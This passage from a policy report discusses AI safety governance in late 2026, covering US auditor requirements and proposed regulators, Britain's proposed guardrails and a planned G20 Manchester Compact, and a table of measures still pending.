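American domestic policy is moving closer to Burnham's third guardrail. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Three proposals in Congress would go further than anything Burnham has proposed by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

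The American objection is therefore mainly to foreign or international authority over American companies, and less to outside checks. Burnham's guardrails could avoid that objection if each state appointed its own experts and enforced its own rules. That would provide weaker assurance, since Britain would have to trust an American auditor's judgement of an American model, and both countries would have to trust a Chinese auditor's judgement of a Chinese model. Byrne argues that the United States and China must ultimately agree on a regime for AI safety. Xi Jinping said in July that AI must always remain under human control, which is almost exactly Burnham's principle, but that does not mean he would admit independent experts to Chinese laboratories.

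The G20 could also proceed without the United States, as it did in November 2025, when it adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott of the summit. A Manchester Compact agreed that way would not include the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What is still only a proposal

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | No agreed text; planned for November 2027 |
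| Four guardrails | British proposals for discussion |
| AISI's international standards | Details due before the Miami summit |
| Independent evaluation by AISI | An offer to companies, not a legal duty |
| AI cabinet committee | Announced, with Burnham as chair |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law; ministers plan to add a review of whether it should cover government services |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |

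Even a completed compact would probably not be legally binding, because G20 declarations are not. Burnham would need legislation to give the guardrails legal force in Britain, and he announced none that would require AI developers to submit models for testing or withdraw dangerous ones. The cybersecurity bill covers services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers.

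Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone kept doubling every five months, it would be about five times greater by then.
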